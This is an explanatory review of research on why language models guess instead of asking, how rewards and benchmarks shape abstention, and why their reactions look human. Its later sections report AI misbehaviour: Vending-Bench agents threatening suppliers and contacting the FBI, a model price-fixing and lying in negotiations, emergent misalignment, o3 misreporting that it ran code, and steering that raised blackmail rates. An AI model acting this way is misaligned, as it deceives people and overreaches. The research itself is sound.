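The rewards are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Their reward models were 72.4 percent accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6 percent accurate for other labelers.

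The 70 percent in the example also refers to a single prompt. Judges might prefer an attempt when the prompt is "Make it better" and there is a draft to work on, but prefer "Sorry, what?" as a reply to "sshdhdh". A reward model that had learned this difference would push the model toward an attempt on the first prompt and away from one on the second. But it could only learn the difference from comparisons on prompts like "sshdhdh", which OpenAI had told its labelers to skip. The example shows only that training can make attempts the rule even when judges don't strongly prefer them, and the 98.6 percent is not a forecast for any actual model.

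### AI judges and checkable answers

Developers now also use AI feedback, in which a model grades or compares replies in place of a person. The derivation does not depend on whether the judge is human, so an AI judge with a mild preference for attempts would have the same effect as a human one. An AI judge is usually a language model too, and will tend to give a verdict even on prompts that a human labeler would have skipped.

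A bigger change is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For a maths problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, and for a coding task it runs tests. Developers use this method heavily for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reward no longer depends on labelers' preferences. But a checker needs a correct answer, so nearly every problem in the training set has one, and a model can complete this training without being given a question it should reject.

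Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects abstention. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. On a solvable problem, that reply earned no more than a wrong answer, so guessing was never worse than admitting ignorance.

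They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, abstained on 30 percent of one set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8 percent afterwards. None of the four trained models abstained on more than 16 percent of any of the three test sets. In one problem, someone had erased a number from a row of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. Shi and colleagues made the problem unsolvable by deleting the information that the row started at 1. The model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

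### Rewarding an objection

The same method has the opposite effect, teaching models to abstain, when the training set contains unanswerable problems and the reward favours saying so. Shi and colleagues replaced 10 percent of their training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 90 to 85 percent. The smallest model hardly changed when 10 percent of the training problems were unanswerable and needed 30 percent.

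The training problems were all mathematical, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" also rose, from 9 to 99 percent. Shi and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That interpretation may be too generous, because all their answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well.

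"I don't know" is also less useful than a reply that identifies what is missing. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built a reward that makes this distinction. They generated 120,000 maths and reasoning problems, each missing a necessary premise, and used an automatic classifier to sort the model's replies into five types. A reply scores 1.0 if it asks for the missing fact, 0.6 if it gives the answer as a formula containing the unknown, and 0.3 if it only abstains. It scores −0.3 if it bases its answer on an openly stated assumption, and −1.0 if it bases its answer on a fact it invents without saying so.

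Tong and colleagues compared this reward with two alternatives on Qwen3-8B, a newer Alibaba model. They used their own benchmark of 274 problems with missing premises and graded replies by the same five types. They also measured the effect on ordinary maths, using GSM8K and the 2024 AIME, a competition with harder problems.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Missing-premise score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
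| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69 | 37.08 |
| Reward for correct answers, solvable problems only | 8.66 | 93.85 | 64.58 |
| Reward also for "I don't know" on unanswerable problems | 48.72 | 88.02 | 63.33 |
| Five-level reward | 51.73 | 91.50 | 64.16 |

Training on solvable problems made the model much better at maths and much worse at noticing a gap in a problem. This decline is well supported, because it also appears on two sets of unanswerable problems that other researchers made, and in a larger Qwen model. The advantage of the five-level reward over plain "I don't know" is less certain for this model, because it is only three points on a scale that ranks replies the same way as the reward used in training. Abstention appeared early in training, while questions and formulas became common more slowly.

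Researchers disagree about whether teaching a model to object makes it worse at ordinary problems. Tong and colleagues found that the more incomplete problems they put in the training mix, the worse the model did on ordinary ones, so they compromised on a mix with about 30 percent incomplete problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found no such loss. It tested two models on 450 hard maths problems before and after training on questions with missing premises, and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. A Qwen3 model went from 86.44 to 86.89 percent and a DeepSeek model from 76.67 to 77.78 percent, and their replies became shorter. Those gains amount to two and five problems, too few to count as an improvement.

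## Why does a model guess what was meant instead of asking?

"Who played Annie?" has at least three correct answers, because screen versions of the musical came out in 1982, 1999 and 2014, each with a different actress. A librarian might well ask a clarifying question before answering, to find out which version the visitor meant. A language model will more often pick one version and name the actress.

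Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, use this example and measured how often ten models asked. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, a dataset built from real Google searches. Human annotators had marked 575 of these questions as ambiguous and 425 as clear. In one test, Su and Cardie told each model to answer the question. In another, they told it to judge whether the question was ambiguous. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then read the answers from the first test and recorded whether each one answered, refused or asked for clarification. (A reply could do more than one of these.)

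Eight of the ten models called between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when they had to judge them. But when they had to answer, seven of the ten gave an answer to more than 95 percent of the same questions, and none answered fewer than 85 percent. Clarifying questions were very rare. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions after which it asked for clarification |
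|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

### How much do the models know?

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't show it. It is well supported that models don't show it, but the claim that they often recognise it is too generous, because most of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B did so about as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. If the two groups count equally, Claude Sonnet was the most accurate of the ten models, at 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

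A few of the "clear" questions may really have been ambiguous because the annotators missed a second reading, but that can't explain most of the errors. AmbigQA also contains versions of the ambiguous questions rewritten to have a single reading, and GPT-4o called about 65 percent of those ambiguous too. The wording of the test may have contributed. The models were told that a question is ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts, and with enough effort you can find a second reading of almost any question.

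Claude Haiku rarely asked for clarification, and it did so slightly more often after clear questions (5.4 percent) than after ambiguous ones.

The answering test may also make the models look more careless than they are, for two reasons. The models were told to answer, which discourages asking. And GPT-5-nano had no category for a reply that covers several readings, so a model that named the actress from each version of *Annie* would count as having simply answered, even though it had dealt with the ambiguity rather well.

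Many products search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt. When Su and Cardie did this with Wikipedia passages, the share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o called ambiguous fell from 80 to 62 percent, and Claude Sonnet's rate of clarifying questions fell from 2.3 to 0.3 percent. The passages could in principle have alerted the models to the other readings, but Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer.

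### Results on 2026 models

All ten models are now old. The newest may be the two Claude models, which are version 3.5 in the paper's text but version 4.5, from autumn 2025, in one of its tables.

Newer models tend to make the opposite mistake when asking is one of their options. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude 5 Sonnet and two other models on 4,320 planning problems, such as choosing an apartment for a group. The problems came in pairs, and in both versions the group has not said which of two preferences ranks higher. In one version, the same apartment is best either way, so the model should choose it. In the other, the best apartment depends on the ranking, so the model should ask. Some problems had no solution, and for those the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements. An exact solver, a program that checks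 every possibility, determined the right response to each problem.

GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6 percent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on problems where it already had enough information to act. It erred on 14 percent of those problems, but on less than 1 percent of the problems that called for a question or a changed requirement. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with error rates of about 22 and 4 percent.

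These figures depend heavily on the instructions. On a separate set of 540 pairs, Li and colleagues added an exact description of what the reply had to contain. Astra then got both halves of a pair right 98 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. The experiment shows that current models can usually tell when a question is necessary, but not how often they would think of asking in an ordinary chat, because the prompt always listed asking among the possible responses.

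Some products now ask questions before they start. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the documentation for OpenAI's deep research feature and for Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. In both, a developer has designed a place for questions, much as in the planning problems.

### Judges who see only one turn

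One proposed cause of guessing is how preference data is collected. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, note that judges usually see the conversation so far and compare candidates for the next reply. A judge might compare "Which version of *Annie* do you mean?" with a complete answer about the 2014 film. The judge can see that the question leaves the user without an answer, but can't see its benefit, which would only appear a turn later. Preference training amplifies small preferences, so even a mild preference for the complete answer could become a near-fixed habit.

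Zhang and colleagues offer this as speculation. They propose judging a model's response only after the conversation has continued. For each question, they collect the answers that different people expected and simulate one user per answer. If the model asks for clarification, each simulated user replies according to what they meant, and the model then answers. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. They score a direct answer the same way, without the extra exchange, and prefer it in a tie so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

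Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?", each with a different version in mind. A direct answer can be right for only one of them, so it scores 1/3. If the model asks which version they mean and then names all three actresses correctly, asking scores 1. If it knows only the actress from 2014, asking also scores 1/3, and the tie goes to the direct answer. Asking therefore wins only when the user's reply helps the model answer more users correctly.

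Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models on these scores and compared them with versions trained on scores from an existing reward model, which had learned from judgements of single replies. They report F1, which measures the overlap between a system's answers and the answers users expected, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Base model | Always answers directly | Always asks, trained on single-reply scores | Always asks, trained on the outcome |
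|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Training on the outcome produced better questions in all three cases. But both kinds of training only ranked clarifying questions against each other, so the experiment shows that judges of single replies are poor at recognising a useful question. The explanation for guessing requires that they prefer an answer to a question, which the experiment did not test.

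Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering, which proved much harder. The Llama 2 version agreed with the human labels about which questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices at the same rate. It did somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the results for GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra show the same difficulty in knowing when to ask.

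More recent work teaches a model when to ask and how to ask in the same course of training, with one reward for each skill. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone made models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their method uses reinforcement learning over several turns. To reward a good question, it measures how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model predict the correct answer:

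gain = log p(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log p(correct answer | conversation without it)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.75, the gain is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A question like "Could you tell me more?" might draw a reply that leaves the probability at 0.25, for a gain of zero. A separate reward at the end of the conversation teaches the model when to ask, because it depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

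### Tests that give no marks for asking

The other proposed cause is the way developers score their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is correct. The expected scores are:

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

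abstain: 0

Guessing therefore earns more points on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

They propose to subtract points for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points while "I don't know" still scores zero. A guess then has a positive expected score if:

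p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. The model should answer only when it is more confident than the threshold. For a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer, the scores work out as follows:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
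| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state in the instructions how confident a model must be to answer. (The paper lists the penalty for a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) They also want the well-known tests that developers compete on to use this scoring. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

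Such tests mark answers right or wrong, so a clarifying question scores zero, the same as a blank. Suppose a user asks about an actress in Annie, and a model assigns a 60 percent probability to the user meaning the 2014 film. If the model names the right actress for any given version 90 percent of the time, answering for the 2014 film has a 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 probability of being right. The guess therefore earns an expected 0.54 points, while asking "Which version?" earns none.

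Penalties for wrong answers would only partly fix this. With a high enough threshold, the guess scores below zero, but "Which version?" still scores zero, the same as "I don't know", even though it is far more useful. To reward the question, the test has to let the user reply, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a question's value only becomes visible in the next turn. After the reply, the model would know which version the user meant and could expect 0.9 points under the original scoring.

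This example goes beyond what Kalai and colleagues claim. They judge a reply by the prompt alone and explicitly exclude cases where the user meant something the prompt didn't state, such as a question about "phones" from someone who meant landlines.

They also argue from incentives and don't measure how much test scores shape a finished model. The best experimental support comes from Shi and colleagues, who used the same scoring as a training reward and saw abstention collapse. The experiment used maths problems, so it is better evidence about abstention than about clarifying questions. No study here separates the effect of right-or-wrong scoring from that of judges who see only one turn, and both may well contribute.

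### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI says its models should sometimes ask instead of guessing. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The version dated October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

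In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists a rule from an earlier version of the spec: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." OpenAI classes this rule as a guideline, so developers and users can override it. For example, a developer can tell the model never to ask questions if nobody will be available to answer them.

The rule doesn't define when a question is appropriate, which leaves a lot to judgement. But it offers a middle course that Su and Cardie's categories miss. A model can answer for the 2014 film and say that it assumed this version. Users who meant that film then have their answer, and any who meant another version can see at once what went wrong.

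### The case for guessing

A wrong guess in a chat is often easy to correct. The user sees the wrong actress, writes "no, the 1982 one", and gets the right answer in the next turn, which is about as much work as answering a clarifying question. When the model guesses correctly, the user saves a turn. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the models that always asked for clarification had the best F1 scores, but they also asked about all 788 clear questions in the test set.

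Asking more questions can make the result worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied programming tasks with missing details, where a model could question a simulated user before the coding began. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, because the extra replies added irrelevant or unusable information to the prompt. A model trained to ask relevant questions that a user could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37 percent while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

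People often guess too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 conversations between pairs of people playing a building game. Only the architect could see the target structure, and only the builder could place blocks. The conversations contained 16 ambiguous references to objects or places, such as "the red end" of a row in which either end might qualify. The builders didn't ask about any of them at the time.

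The builders usually acted on one reading and waited for a correction. In one conversation, the architect told the builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed which block that was, the architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed it and asked "like that?". The builders did ask when an instruction left out something they needed, such as the colour or direction of the blocks. At least one clarifying question appeared in 77 percent of the conversations.

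Acting first sometimes wasted effort. One builder heard "now the same thing on the other side", went ahead, and then had to redo much of the work. When Madge and colleagues gave a language model the same conversation up to that point, it asked whether it should mirror the blocks. Across the 16 ambiguous references, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five, the most of any model tested. But the models had instructions that they "MUST" include a question if anything was unclear, and the human builders didn't, so the comparison can't show that models are naturally more careful than people. It does suggest that a model that guesses at an ambiguous phrase behaves much as a human partner would, at least where mistakes are easy to see and undo.

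Questions can also have a side effect on the person who answers them. Zheng and colleagues had 180 participants use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three recommendations, all prepared in advance, and two of them broke a requirement plainly stated in the task.

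The participants who had answered questions were more satisfied, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9 in the other group, and felt the assistant understood them better. They also checked the recommendations less, spending an average of 55 seconds reading each one, compared with 81 seconds, and accepting 52 percent of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39 percent.

Acceptance of correct recommendations also rose by a similar amount, from 61 to 76 percent, so the questions seem to have made participants more accepting in general rather than worse at telling good advice from bad. Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of errors in both groups, so the experiment didn't measure the benefit of the errors that a good question should prevent in real use. The participants also didn't have to live with their choices.

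Participants accepted recommendations containing an error more often when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60 percent) than when it was elsewhere (43 percent). For example, the assistant asked whether participants wanted to install the smart lock themselves. Some who said yes were recommended a lock they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive, although the task required installation within one week.

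## Why do the reactions look human?

If a user asks a model to check "the contract I attached" but forgets to attach it, the model will usually say that there is no contract, in much the same words a colleague would use. Other reactions are stranger. Models have apologised abjectly for failing at a puzzle, expressed panic over a video game, and threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention" over goods the supplier had in fact sent.

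Calling such a reaction human-like can mean that its wording resembles a person's, that the computation behind it resembles human thought or emotion, or that the model feels something. Anyone can check the wording by reading it. Researchers have begun to examine the computation by measuring activity inside the network, but their experiments can't show whether a model feels anything.

### Panic, apologies and a blue blazer

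Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse at the same time, according to a 2025 report by the Gemini team, which Marks and colleagues cite. Other models have described themselves as if they had bodies. A Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and blamed an error on miscopying a number from the screen.

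The most elaborate reactions come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which language models ran a vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock from suppliers by email, and instructed a helper program to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. If a model stopped using its tools, it received an automatic message to continue its mission.

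The trouble usually began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the model assumed the order had arrived by that morning, although it might come later in the day. The helper then reported an error because it had nothing to put in the machine. A person could have checked again later, but several models concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

| Model | Mistake | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
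| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Took an order as delivered, then "closed" the business | Reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cyber crime |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Checked the stock once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had sent nothing | Threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Took an order as delivered, and thought its money was gone when about half was left | Wrote that it was "hoping for a miracle" |
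| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Decided that the business had failed | Begged for something to do to escape "this existential dread" |
| o3-mini | Took an order as delivered | Looked for somebody to resolve the problem, and later typed the names of its tools instead of using them |

A nervous business owner might conceivably write to the FBI. But when the automatic messages kept coming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered with entries from a federal crime database, and then with a notice that the business was impossible under the laws of physics. This looks less like a frightened person than like a text carrying on in its own style. Each message was more extreme than the ones before it, so a still more extreme message became a likely continuation. (Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation.)

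Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after it began to narrate its own situation as a story about a listless agent "staring into the digital void". In the story, the agent looked again at the date of an email and realised that the goods might have arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine. The model then restocked the machine and made some sales.

Conversation length alone does not seem to explain the breakdowns. The models' context window held only the latest 30,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after that window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Backlund and Petersson also had one person play for five hours. That person ended with $844 and had no such breakdown, but a single player can't show how often people would have one.

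These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and a version in which several models compete. Newer models can misbehave in ways more typical of a business. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise profits in a simulation, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

### The Assistant as a character

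Marks and colleagues explain these reactions with their persona selection model. Predicting text requires keeping track of the people in it, so during pre-training the network learns many characters, or personas, including fictional people and machines. Post-training then makes some traits of one character, the Assistant, more likely and others less likely. The network replies to an odd message as this character probably would.

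On this account, "I don't see a contract" is the likely reply to a missing contract because the corpus contains many people telling each other that an attachment is missing, and post-training has made the Assistant a helpful and competent person. The model needs no special routine for this. The same reasoning covers less useful reactions. A person who had failed at something eight times in a row might apologise or despair, and a model that predicts a person-like Assistant may write the same. The blazer would be a case where the model wrote the character as a human instead of an AI.

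Marks and colleagues credit earlier versions of the idea to Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025).

The researchers know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward expressions of distress, and panic does not help Gemini play Pokémon, so they think these emotions probably come from human characters in the pretraining data. The Assistant also draws on fictional AIs. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a runaway AI's goal. The opening words presuppose a secret goal, so the continuation does not reveal a real one. But post-training is unlikely to have taught the model to care about paperclips,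 so the continuation most likely came from stories about AI.

Sometimes the model doesn't respond as the character at all. A bug in a developer's code might leave a template unfilled and send the model the literal text "{prompt}". Claude Opus 4.5 responded to that text with many lines of Python, apparently continuing a program that calls Anthropic's service. No helpful person would reply like that, but the Python is a plausible continuation of a file containing "{prompt}".

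### What narrow training does to the whole character

If post-training shapes a character, then training on one narrow behaviour should also change traits that go with it. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for each training example, what sort of person would give that reply to that message. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that person.

When researchers trained a model to insert security holes into code that users had requested, it also began to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. Someone who sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, but someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic bird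 names led it to say that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post by Marks and colleagues objects that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so if the model had stayed friendly, that would also have seemed to support persona selection. The commenter would put more weight on surprising predictions made in advance.

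One of the post's authors replied that the training examples had security holes inserted for no apparent reason, unlike ordinary careless code. The commenter disagreed, since plenty of developers write such code, but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The objection seems at least partly right about the insecure code. To apply the theory, you have to judge what a reply implies about its writer, and it is easy to make that judgement fit the result once you know it.

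A fair test with bad input would be to read a model's post-training examples, predict from them how the model will react to a missing attachment or repeated rejection, and then check the prediction.

The theory can also explain reactions that don't look human. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned privately that this was correct, answered "No", then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent person and failed, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but a theory that attributes every inhuman reaction to poor acting is hard to refute from behaviour alone.

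### The Assistant inside the network

As the network processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to a concept, such as sarcasm. They can also strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs to see whether the output changes, which is called steering. If the Assistant comes from characters the model learned during pre-training, the patterns behind its behaviour should already exist in the base model and also appear when the model reads about other people.

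Marks and colleagues collect several such findings. Tools that split a base model's activations into recognisable features usually still work on the model after post-training. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to sarcastic or secretive people in ordinary text, and strengthening these features made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Wang and colleagues traced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o mainly to a feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

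Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about why the Assistant seems human. They identified a direction in the activations, the "Assistant Axis", that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing the activations toward the other end made models respond as if they were not AI assistants. The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from the Assistant's end, and the model then behaved less like the Assistant.

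Post-training does add new features, but one study found that they made up less than 1 percent of the total. They were often involved in refusing requests or responding to false information. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret. If so, the published evidence would make the Assistant look more like a borrowed human character than it is.

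### Does the model have tendencies of its own?

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the model might influence what the model writes. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In a view between these, post-training might teach the model a simple rule for switching between characters, such as choosing whichever one keeps the user talking.

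One experiment shows that the Assistant character's preferences can influence text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability.

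A pure simulation of the user and the coin would not favour heads. Post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's own lines, but the result doesn't show how. The model might have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits might carry over into every character the model writes. Other evidence counts against a hidden agent with stable aims. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might.

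Some critics doubt that talk of characters and simulation helps at all. Violet Hour, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, collected objections to the earlier "simulator" view, including a warning from the researcher Alex Turner that it can give "a false sense of understanding". A LessWrong commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues argues that after heavy reinforcement learning the model is no longer just a text predictor, so the distinction between the Assistant and the model no longer holds. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger post-training could have this effect. They have the impression that the theory's predictions of behaviour did not become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they give no measurements.

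### How much comes from post-training?

A simpler explanation is that developers train models to sound warm and conversational. Such training probably explains much of their everyday politeness. OpenAI's labelers, for example, had to picture a customer assistant who was trying to help. But such training is a much weaker explanation for despair, which no developer is likely to want.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested how models react when they are stuck on a task. They gave nine models number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer, often with just "No, that's not right. Try again." They also rejected answers to ordinary questions, including "What is the capital of France?" Claude Sonnet 4 rated each reply for expressed frustration from 0 to 10. GPT-5-mini re-rated 260 of the replies, and 78 percent of its scores were within one point of Claude Sonnet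 4's.

After seven rejections, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, had shown strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more) in over 70 percent of conversations. In one reply, it wrote that it was "BREAKING DOWN". Google's closed Gemini models also scored high, though they didn't become incoherent. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families was below 1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "ugh" and "argh" at worst, and GPT-5.2 stayed almost entirely technical. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* states that all modern language models sometimes act as if they had emotions, which may be true, but how much they do so varies greatly between models.

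Soligo and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo to find where the difference arises. Base models aren't built for chat, so the researchers gave each version the opening of a reply and let it continue. They took the openings from 20 Gemma replies that sounded frustrated and had Claude paraphrase them so that Gemma's style would not bias the results. Some openings stopped after 20 tokens, while the text was still neutral, and others stopped where the emotional language began.

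The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved fairly similarly, especially on the puzzles. Post-training made Gemma express more frustration and the other two less. From neutral openings, post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6 percent of continuations, compared with 2 percent for its base model and none for post-trained Qwen or OLMo.

This fits the idea that base models can already portray frustrated people, and that post-training determines how often the Assistant behaves like one. But persona selection did not predict which company's Assistant would be anxious. Soligo and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because Google has not published the details of Gemma's post-training. They suggest studying OLMo, whose developers are more open, to find out which part of its training suppresses distress.

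They then trained Gemma to give calmer replies. They paired 280 frustrated replies to number puzzles with calm replies to the same puzzles, and used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the calm ones. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, including on questions unrelated to numbers, and scores on maths and reasoning tests did not drop. You would expect such narrow training to have this broad an effect if it had altered the Assistant's character.

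One result, however, counts mildly against this theory. Training Gemma simply to imitate 650 calm replies did not reduce its frustration, and one version slightly increased it. If the model learns what sort of person would write its training examples, this should have produced a calmer Assistant, though details of the training may explain why it didn't.

Even the calmed model could not reliably recover once the text already expressed distress. When Soligo and colleagues had it continue a very distressed reply from near the end, 38 percent of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about as many as for the base model. The long spirals in *Vending-Bench* may have a similar cause, since every distressed message stays in the text that the model continues.

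### Is the likeness only in the wording?

A model could write "I'm panicking" because those words often follow a run of failures, without any internal state that corresponds to panic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction, or emotion vector, for each word, and they could then measure how active it was in any other text.

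The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Raising the stated dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 made the "terrified" vector more active just before the Assistant's reply, although nothing else in the message changed.

The vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. An activity rated 212 points above another would normally be chosen over it about 77 percent of the time. In a scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive, strengthening "desperate"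 made blackmail more common and strengthening "calm" made it rarer.

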